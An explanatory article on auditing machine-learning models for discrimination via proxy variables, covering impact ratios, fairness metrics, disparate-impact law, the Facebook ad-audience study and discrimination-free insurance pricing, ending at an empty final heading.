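# Testing machine-learning models for reliance on protected attributes: proxy variables, reweighting and adversarial debiasing

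## What an audit for protected attributes measures

Machine-learning models find patterns in records of past cases and use them to predict something about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or do well in a job. Banks, employers and public agencies act on such predictions every day. Many countries legally restrict how far these institutions may treat people differently based on protected attributes such as race, sex, age and nationality. A model can conflict with these restrictions even if the attribute isn't one of its inputs, because other inputs, called proxy variables, carry much the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode is a strong predictor of race, and a first name usually indicates sex.

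An audit for protected attributes checks how a model treats the groups those attributes define. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside researcher or the developer's own staff, and methods range from comparing approval rates to retraining the model and observing what changes. Two retraining methods, reweighting and adversarial debiasing, were developed to correct models but can also be used to test them. Reweighting gives some training examples more weight than others so that group and outcome are no longer correlated in the data. Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict each person's group from the first model. Training continues until the adversary can no longer do this.

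### Inputs, proxies and outcomes

People who commission an audit tend to want a yes or no answer to "does the model discriminate?" That question combines three others: whether the model takes the protected attribute as an input, whether it relies on proxies for the attribute, and whether its outcomes differ between groups.

Direct use of a protected attribute, differences in outcomes between groups, and reliance on proxies each require different evidence. Anyone with the list of inputs can check whether the attribute is on it. Comparing outcomes requires only the decisions and each person's group, not access to the model. Reliance on proxies is harder to establish because an auditor has to show both that some inputs can reveal group membership (proxy capacity) and that the model's output depends on that information (proxy use).

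Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model may take sex as an input but give it a weight of zero. A lender may use group membership as an input to approve equal shares of each group. Equal approval rates can also hide a proxy. Suppose a lender marks down applicants from a district where a minority lives, but gives first-time borrowers a bonus that happens to favour the same minority. The two effects can cancel out in the overall figures, even though every minority applicant from the district who has borrowed before is still marked down. Unequal outcomes may come from an input such as existing debt, which bears directly on repayment and happens to differ between the groups.

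The law draws a related distinction. Disparate treatment means basing decisions about people on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule produces unequal outcomes between groups without adequate justification. (European lawyers speak of direct and indirect discrimination.) Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, only disparate treatment requires intent. Disparate treatment corresponds only loosely to a model's use of inputs and proxies, and disparate impact only loosely to its outcomes. The National Law Review points out that a statistical comparison of outcomes is a method, not a legal theory, and that plaintiffs can also use data to prove intentional discrimination.

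### An invented lender

To illustrate the measures, this section uses an invented lender with records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 each from groups A and B. Its loan officers approved 300 applicants from A and 150 from B. Most of group A live in the South district and most of group B in the North.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 of 100 approved | 120 of 400 approved | 180 of 500 (36%) |
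| South | 240 of 400 approved | 30 of 100 approved | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| Total | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

In both districts, the approval rate is 60% for group A and 30% for group B. An applicant's district therefore adds nothing to a prediction of approval if the applicant's group is already known. It adds a good deal if the group is unknown, but only because the two groups are distributed differently between the districts. Real data are never this simple, since a district may also carry information about property values or local jobs. Separating this from information about group membership is a large part of an auditor's work.

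These records don't show how the officers reached their decisions. They may have considered group membership, a proxy for it, or incomes that the table leaves out. Any of these would be consistent with the same 450 approvals.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure of outcomes is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the invented lender, it is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. Equal selection rates, which researchers call demographic parity, would give a ratio of 1.

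In 1978, four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They would generally treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. Employers cared about the threshold because a hiring test without adverse impact did not need validation, a costly technical study to show that the test relates to the job. Decades later, machine-learning developers adopted the same threshold as a definition of fairness, and some vendors cite meeting it as a sign that their product complies with the law.

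Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it is a mistake to treat the four-fifths rule as a legal test, which it has never been. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well, though very few cases succeed this way. The impact ratio matters only at the first step, and courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive even there. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

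The ratio used in the four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex, while the other has only ten of each and hires three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for adverse impact on men instead.

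Courts therefore also look at statistical significance: how likely a gap this large would be to turn up by chance if the procedure treated both groups alike. They have used Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. A close relative, the z-test, divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two selection rates, $s$ is the overall rate, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. A value beyond about 2 is significant at the conventional 5% level. For the invented lender, $z$ is 0.30 divided by 0.0315, or 9.5, which practically rules out chance. With the same approval rates but only ten applicants in each group, $z$ would be 1.3. Even for the larger of the two imagined firms, $z$ is only 1.6, so its ratio of 0.67 is not significant at the 5% level, although it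 is well under four-fifths.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough applicants. A large employer can therefore fail a test that a smaller employer with a wider gap passes. Courts consider both the size of the gap and its significance, without a fixed formula.

The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although it rejects 27% of its Black applicants and only 10% of its white ones. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective employer is obviously the bigger threat to equal opportunity.

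Most models produce a score, and a person then picks the cut-off. If the two groups' scores are distributed differently, the impact ratio depends on the cut-off, so a developer can choose one that passes while the ranking still favours one group. If the employer then interviews from the top of the ranking down, the passing ratio is a poor guide to who gets the job. Raghavan and Kim describe developers of hiring tools who run the statistical tests, remove inputs that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. The developers call this a good-faith effort against discrimination, but it can also leave a future plaintiff without the statistics needed to open a case.

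### Error rates, calibration and the conflict between measures

Selection rates don't measure whether the selections were correct. Two other measures compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Among people who have the outcome, the model must select the same share of each group, and likewise among people who don't have it. Calibration by group requires people with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. If 70% of the A applicants with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the outcome, so should 70% of the B applicants with that score.

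No useful model can have all of these properties when the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, differs between groups. If the invented lender trains a model to predict its officers' approvals, the base rates are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups satisfies equalized odds. In A, it selects 240 of the 300 people the officers approved and 40 of the 200 they refused, for a selection rate of 280 out of 500, or 56%. In B, it selects 120 of the 150 approved and 70 of the 350 refused, for a selection rate of 190 out of 500, or 38%. The impact ratio is 0.68.

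No tuning gets around this. A group's selection rate is its base rate $p$ times the true positive rate (TPR), plus $1-p$ times the false positive rate (FPR). With equal error rates, the gap between the groups is therefore

$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when TPR equals FPR. The model then selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the outcome.

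Calibration fails in the same example. Of the 280 people the model selects in A, the officers had approved 240, or 86%. In B, they had approved 120 of 190, or 63%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with a given score has the outcome are the group's overall odds multiplied by how much more common that score is among people with the outcome than among people without it. Equalized odds makes the multiplier the same in both groups. But the overall odds are 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so the same score corresponds to different odds of the outcome in each group, unless the model predicts with certainty.

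Calibration and demographic parity also conflict, though less completely. Calibrated scores must average 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. Their selection rates might be equal at a particular cut-off, but cannot be equal at every cut-off.

A model that reproduced all the officers' decisions would satisfy equalized odds and calibration, and its impact ratio would be 0.5. Whether that is a good result depends on how far the officers' decisions can be trusted, which these measures can't show. If the officers refused members of B out of prejudice, the model meets both criteria by copying their prejudice, and only the gap in selection rates hints at the problem. If the gap reflects a real difference in ability to repay, equalizing the rates would mean lending to people who are likely to default, which would harm them.

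Trusting the recorded outcome has gone wrong in practice. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for additional care by predicting their future health-care costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked the scores against actual costs could have found nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should ask who chose the target and why before comparing error rates.

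### Disparate-impact law at the end of 2026

The US federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against it. The EEOC had stopped pursuing such cases by the end of that September, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*, and in December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate-impact liability for organizations that receive federal money. The department's lawyers went furthest on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) called the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional and confined liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They argued that fear of liability pushes employers to decide by race. They also held that a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination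 if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which would cast doubt on many corrections to biased models. The EEOC has since sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In December 2026 the commission also voted 2-1 to stop collecting employers' figures on their workers' race and sex, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to Hsu's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

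Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Private litigants and civil rights groups, who brought most of the cases that shaped this law, can still sue. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that unjustified disparate impacts remain unlawful. The guidance only restates existing law, but many states have also been amending their own disparate-impact laws, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The European Union still prohibits indirect discrimination unless the defendant can show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. The EU's AI Act will also require conformity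 assessments and fundamental-rights impact assessments for high-risk systems, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

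## Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

Institutions usually respond to discrimination law by leaving the protected attribute out of their models. Lenders' algorithms typically exclude race and gender for this reason, according to Coots, Bartlett and colleagues in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Equal Protection under Algorithms*, describe a legal consensus in the United States against using race and report that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude it. A blind model never receives the attribute in training or in use, but it can still treat groups differently because the remaining inputs capture part of the attribute's effect.

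### How other inputs absorb the effect

In linear models this is a textbook problem called omitted-variable bias, as *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) points out. Suppose the recorded outcome $y$ depends on a permitted input $x$ and on group membership $g$:

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma g + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the input within each group, $\gamma$ is the difference between groups among people with the same input, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, which has no correlation with either. A second regression predicts group membership from the input: $g = \pi + \delta x + u$. Substituting it into the first gives

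$$y = (\alpha + \gamma\pi) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,x + (\gamma u + \varepsilon)$$

A developer who regresses $y$ on $x$ alone therefore estimates $\beta + \gamma\delta$ instead of $\beta$. The extra term is zero only if group makes no difference to the outcome once $x$ is known ($\gamma = 0$) or if $x$ carries no information about group ($\delta = 0$).

For the invented lender, let $g$ be 1 for group A and $x$ be 1 for the South. Within each group, applicants from the two districts had the same approval rate, so $\beta$ is 0. Within each district, A's approval rate was 30 percentage points higher than B's, so $\gamma$ is 0.30. Group A made up 20% of applicants in the North and 80% in the South, so $\delta$ is 0.60. The South's coefficient in the blind regression is therefore 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18, even though district made no difference to approval rates within either group.

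The blind model thus scores every applicant from the North 0.36 and every applicant from the South 0.54. The mean score is 0.396 in group B and 0.504 in group A, a ratio of 0.79. A model that also used group membership would score everyone in group A 0.60 and everyone in group B 0.30, a ratio of 0.5. Removing group membership narrows the gap in mean scores from 0.30 to 0.108.

If the lender turns the scores into decisions by approving everyone above 0.45, it approves every applicant in the South and none in the North. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25, which is half the ratio of the officers' own decisions. The officers had approved 120 of the 400 B applicants in the North, and the model refuses them all. A lender that removed group membership expecting to improve on its officers' record would therefore get a worse one. Much of the disparity comes from the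 cut-off, which turns a modest difference in probability into approval for everyone in one region and refusal for everyone in the other. With the group-aware model, the same cut-off would approve all of A and none of B.

The better the inputs predict group membership, the more of the gap remains after the protected attribute is removed. When the inputs have no effect of their own, as here, the gap in a linear model's mean scores is $\gamma R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. District alone explains 36%, so the gap is 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.108. With enough additional inputs to explain 90%, the gap would be 0.27, almost as large as the 0.30 gap with the attribute included. Removing the attribute therefore offers less protection as a firm collects more data.

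None of this is peculiar to linear regression. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write the general case as

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

where $\mu(x,d)$ is the best prediction for a person with inputs $x$ in group $d$, and $\mu(x)$ is the best prediction without the group. A blind prediction is the average of the group-aware ones, weighted by the probability of each group given the inputs. For the South, this is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54. Nobody programmed the model to guess an applicant's group. The guess is implicit in the best blind prediction, whatever algorithm a developer uses to approximate it.

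### When a correlated input is a proxy

An input can correlate with a protected attribute and predict the outcome for a separate reason. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) therefore define proxy discrimination narrowly in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. A neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group qualifies only if the harm is part of what makes the practice useful to the firm. The firm need not intend this or know about it.

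In one hypothetical case, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which are strong predictors of certain cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely than other people to have a family connection to these cancers. The model is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It probably isn't doing so on race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race. To check an input, an analyst adds the protected attribute to the model and sees whether the input still predicts the outcome. In the invented lender's model, the coefficient on district drops from 0.18 to zero, so district fails the check completely.

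Whether better data would solve the problem depends on why the attribute is predictive. Suppose a job requires tall people and the employer has no record of applicants' heights. Sex is then a rough guide to height, and a model that isn't given applicants' sex may infer it from data such as viewing habits. If the employer records heights, the model can use those instead. Car insurance is harder because sex predicts claims partly through how carefully people drive. Young women drive more carefully than young men, and insurers long had no direct measure of care, though devices that record sudden braking are starting to supply one. No such substitute exists for the gene that causes Huntington's disease. If the law forbids an insurer to use the test result, any trace of it in other data, such as visits to a support group's website, will improve the insurer's predictions, so more data makes proxy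 discrimination worse.

Prince and Schwarcz are also sceptical of banning the obvious proxies. Banning postcodes makes sense against redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, because people chose that proxy deliberately. But a learning algorithm with thousands of inputs will use less obvious proxies if the obvious ones are banned.

### A test on Facebook's advertising tools

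Facebook tried removing protected attributes from an ad-targeting tool. The tool, Lookalike Audiences, took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in March 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to build a separate version for housing, credit and employment ads, called Special Ad Audiences. This version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and whom they were "interested in".

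Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference the removal made. They used public voter records to compile lists of 10,000 people of known make-up, such as only women or only people aged 18 to 24. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, ran the same ad to both, and compared Facebook's figures on who saw it. Facebook's delivery system also skews who sees an ad (when a list was half men, about 70% of deliveries to its Lookalike audience went to men), but this should affect both audiences alike.

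Removing the protected attributes made little difference. When the list contained only women, women received 96.1% of deliveries to the Lookalike audience and 91.2% of deliveries to the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, men received over 99% and over 95%, respectively. With lists of people aged 18 to 24, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers had to estimate it. They uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina, then checked how far Facebook's estimate of an audience's reach fell when they excluded each list. In one case, excluding the white voters cut the estimate from 397,000 to 360,000. Facebook could reach about 81,000 people on the white list, so roughly 46% of them were in the audience. The full results were:

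| List used to build the audience | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

On these figures, the blind tool was no less skewed by race than the original. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 separate lists for each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed. The evidence is weaker for race than for gender because most people in each audience were on neither voter list. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the evidence on race suggestive. A similar test on party registration found a smaller skew with both tools.

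The researchers then acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. Their source list was 11,000 Facebook employees, whom they matched by generating possible company email addresses. A job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience went to men 88% of the time, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48% of deliveries, compared with 15%. An employer could easily have chosen this tool because it did not use age or gender.

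The researchers don't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement. Removing gender from the inputs was unlikely to work here, because when everyone on the source list is a woman, being a woman is most of what the list has in common, and online behaviour evidently predicts gender very well. In the regression above, both $\gamma$ and $R^2$ are close to their maximum. A loan model would normally be less extreme, because repayment depends on much besides sex. After another settlement in 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, began adjusting the delivery of such ads directly, using a system that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) evaluate in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

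### Where blindness helps and where it backfires

Other results are also discouraging. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that dropping gender from the Adult data, a standard set of census records used to predict income, left both the disparate impact and the accuracy of several algorithms almost unchanged. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) included removal among the methods they tested on four real policy problems. They found that many of the methods were inconsistent in how much they improved fairness, and they cite earlier research in which leaving the attribute out failed to reduce bias or even increased it. Amsterdam's first model for screening welfare applications also left out protected attributes, and it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

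Removing the protected attribute can still reduce a disparity, as it did slightly for gender in Facebook's audiences. It also ensures that two applicants with identical inputs get identical scores, whatever their group. A developer can't add an explicit penalty for one group, and compliance is easy to check. That clarity appeals to lawmakers, some of whom also restrict proxies. Kabir and Ruan's *Anonymous Loan Applications and Racial Disparities* cites the US Fair Housing Act, which bars lenders from considering a neighbourhood's racial composition, and California's Proposition 103, which excludes zip codes from the permitted inputs for insurance prices. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have let a defendant rebut a disparate-impact claim by showing that its model was predictive and didn't rely on close proxies. Sapiezynski and colleagues regarded their results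 as evidence against that approach.

Removing the protected attribute from a model also looks better when the alternative is a human decision-maker. Bartlett and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), estimated that discrimination led US lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in approvals by FinTech lenders, which process applications online, and less discrimination in prices when algorithms set them. This supports taking loan officers out of the process, but it doesn't test the effect of removing race from a model, since online lending may also have increased competition and made it easier to shop around.

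Leaving the attribute out can also hurt the group that the law is meant to protect, when the same input means different things in different groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives the example of first-generation college graduates, who may finish with lower grades than other graduates with the same potential. Suppose a first-generation graduate with an average of 3.2 typically does as well in a job as other graduates with 3.5. A model that includes first-generation status can learn this and adjust, but a model without it has to use the same relationship between grades and job performance for everybody. That relationship mostly reflects the majority, so the model underrates first-generation graduates. Similarly, if young women have fewer car accidents than young men with the same recorded history, an insurance price that ignores sex overcharges the women.

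Withholding other relevant information can backfire in the same way. "Ban the box" laws aim to help people with criminal records by stopping employers from asking about records on initial applications. Prince and Schwarcz cite research suggesting that some employers instead assume that Black applicants are more likely to have a record, and hire fewer of them.

The economists Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue from a theoretical model that wanting more equal outcomes is a reason to change how predictions are used in decisions, but not to restrict what an algorithm learns from. They would require firms to disclose their algorithms but would not otherwise restrict training. This approach relies heavily on someone being able to understand the disclosures and act on them.

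### Averaging the attribute out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes using the protected attribute in training but not to distinguish between people. The developer first fits the model with the attribute included, so that each permitted input's coefficient reflects only its relationship to the outcome among people of the same group. When making predictions, the developer replaces each person's attribute with the population average.

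For the invented lender, the first step gives 0.30 + 0 × South + 0.30 × A. Half the applicants belong to group A, so the second step sets A to 0.5 for everyone, and every applicant scores 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.45. Equal scores are right for these records, because district was informative only about group.

The method is more useful when an input has some predictive value of its own. If approval rates within each group had been 10 points higher for South applicants, perhaps because their homes were better collateral, the blind model would give the South a coefficient of 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28. Removing district would discard both parts, while Pope and Sydnor's method discards only the 0.18 that comes from the proxy effect. This is why they present it as more accurate than a ban on contentious inputs. The method doesn't remove disparities that come from the inputs themselves, so Group A's mean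 score would still be 0.06 higher than B's because more of its members live in the South.

Pope and Sydnor argued for keeping the protected attribute during training and illustrated this with data from a US programme that ranks unemployed people by how likely they are to exhaust their benefits and refers them to job services (Coffey Communications, *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 2007). Žliobaitė makes the same argument in *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), saying that without the attribute, a developer can't work out how much of an observed inequality is justifiable. She adds that the lawyers she had spoken to wanted it removed anyway.

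Dobbie and Yang studied New York City's pretrial system, where judges decide which defendants to detain before trial. They found that nearly all commonly used algorithms include inputs that correlate with race, and that the resulting proxy effects disadvantage Black defendants. They then designed two algorithms to eliminate these effects, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

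Insurance researchers have developed the idea furthest, partly because the European Union forbids insurers to use gender in setting prices. Lindholm and his co-authors define a "discrimination-free price", and in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) they name Pope and Sydnor's method as an antecedent. The formula differs from the blind prediction in one place:

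$$\mu^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d)$$

The insurer calculates what each customer would pay as a member of each group, then averages the results using weights $P^*(d)$ that do not depend on the customer's inputs. The weights are normally each group's share of all customers. This works with any model, including one in which an input affects the groups differently. The averaged prices may not match expected claims in total, but the insurer can correct this by choosing different weights.

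An insurer needs to know its customers' protected attributes to fit $\mu(x,d)$, but often doesn't. The multi-task paper partly solves this with a neural network that takes only the permitted inputs, produces one price for each group, and fills in missing attributes with its own predictions during training. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every attribute was available, and much more accurate when many were missing. Other researchers have extended the price itself. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes work that separates an attribute's influence into different causal pathways, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected attributes at once.

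A price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail the usual group fairness measures. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which expected claims depend on one permitted input, $X_1$, and the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction. Charging $X_1$ does not discriminate by proxy, but it violates demographic parity, because $X_1$ is slightly correlated (0.1) with the attribute, and it also violates equalized odds. It violates predictive parity too, a relative of calibration that requires people with the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group, because a second input strongly correlated with the attribute affects how variable a person's claims are but not their average. Lindholm and colleagues point out that requiring demographic parity here would allow an insurer to charge this price if its customers happened to show no correlation between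 $X_1$ and the attribute, but would prevent a competitor whose customers did show one from charging it.

### Objections to training with the attribute

The averaging method relies on the fitted model to separate the effect of group from everything else, but prejudice in the recorded outcomes can't always be separated cleanly. Suppose the invented lender's officers had been harsher on group B in the North, approving 10% of its members there and 30% in the South, while approving 60% of group A everywhere. Averaging the two groups' rates gives the North a score of 0.35 and the South 0.45. The district scores now include part of the officers' prejudice, and most of the people it harms are in group B. Prince and Schwarcz note that other researchers have warned against using the method where the outcome itself is biased.

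They also list practical problems. The firm has to collect sensitive data and measure exactly how predictive it is, and having this information might tempt some firms to discriminate deliberately. Complex models make the procedure expensive, and regulators may lack the expertise to tell whether a firm has carried it out honestly.

The legal objection is that the procedure classifies people by race or sex in order to stop race or sex from affecting their scores. Prince and Schwarcz expect a constitutional challenge if a government required it. A defender could answer that the finished model assigns everyone the same value for the attribute, so changing an applicant's race would not change the score. That answer may not satisfy the Justice Department, given its lawyers' view of changes meant to alter the racial balance. A lender could argue that its purpose was to remove the influence of race,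 whatever happened to the balance, but unlike a lender with a blind model, it would have to make that argument with race in its training data.

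## Finding proxy variables among the inputs

Lenders in the United States usually screen a model's inputs for proxies. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, drawing on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Reviewers first check the inputs for protected attributes and for anything with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then check whether any remaining input is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", in one lawyer's words. Many firms keep green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones may not go into a model. The details vary widely between firms. Regulators have given no figure for "highly correlated", and researchers disagree about whether correlation is the right measure.

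### What makes an input a proxy

On the loosest definition, an input is a proxy for race if it correlates with race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, objects that this covers nearly everything, because most facts about people correlate at least weakly with race. An auditor who goes "proxy fishing" can also choose the population in which to look for a correlation, which might be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Even a strong correlation is not always a problem. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, but a doctor who tests for it to predict the disease is not using it as a stand-in for race.

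Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition, an input is a proxy only if its predictive power comes from its link to the protected group. The Federal Reserve used much the same definition when Congress asked it to study credit scores. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), the Federal Reserve used a 2007 database that matched credit records to demographic data and concluded that credit scores affect racial groups differently, but that the information in them does not act as a proxy for race.

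This definition excludes the sickle-cell test, which predicts the disease within every racial group, but it may exclude too much. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) imagines a bank whose algorithm never receives applicants' race but uses their zip codes, and so turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would predict repayment even among people of the same race, and this definition would not count them as proxies. Hellman had earlier proposed that an input is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the group. That definition includes the zip codes but misses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, because they would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

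Other researchers call an input a proxy only if there is a causal path from the attribute to the input. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which education enlarges people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. A hiring algorithm that rewards a large vocabulary then disadvantages believers, but vocabulary is not a proxy for religion under the causal definition, because religion has no effect on vocabulary. Tschantz gives a counterexample to this definition. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high health-care costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low costs, and neither causes the other, yet willingness is plainly a stand-in for low costs.

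US constitutional law treats a neutral rule as discriminatory only if it was adopted with intent to discriminate. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, because the legislature had not adopted it in order to exclude women. By that standard, machine-learning models almost never use proxies, because people rarely instruct them to.

Hellman doubts that facts about statistics or ordinary usage can settle which definition of a proxy is right. Calling an input a proxy for race means holding that its use deserves the same scrutiny as the use of race. The right definition therefore depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race, and people disagree about both. Tschantz doesn't choose a definition either. Each test an auditor might run implements one of these definitions, so an input can fail one test and pass another.

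### Correlation, mutual information and combinations of inputs

Audits usually start by measuring proxy capacity. In the invented lender's data, the correlation between district and group is 0.6. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can be near zero even for an input that reveals the group, such as income when a minority's members cluster around the middle. Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about the group, and it works for relationships of any shape. With two groups of equal size, the uncertainty is one bit. Learning an applicant's district cuts it to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

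Both measures are averages over everyone, so they can hide individual values that almost always indicate a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult census data on a scale from 0 to 1. The best predictor of sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271. Yet a table of counts showed that 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were male and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were female. The score was low because the variable has other values, such as "own child", that predict sex poorly. Counts can also mislead. All 23 people from Laos belonged to the census category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, but 23 is a small sample, and a search across enough values and groups will find some matches by chance.

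Checking inputs one at a time also misses proxies formed by combinations of inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that began admitting girls. After a while, attendance alone only weakly predicts sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended the school is male.

Two inputs can even reveal a protected attribute together when neither reveals anything about it alone. Tschantz points out that the language people speak at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants if one also knows which country they live in. Suppose, for simplicity, that a lender has equal numbers of French and German speakers in France and the same numbers in Germany, and that the only immigrants are those who speak the other country's language. Half of the speakers of each language and half of the customers in each country are then immigrants. Language and country each have zero correlation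 and zero mutual information with being an immigrant, but together they identify every immigrant.

An auditor can detect such combinations by training a classifier to predict the group from all the inputs together. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, so that the classifier can find any pattern the audited model could. For example, a small decision tree would predict the group correctly for all the French and German customers, but a linear classifier would learn nothing from them.

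### The link to the four-fifths rule

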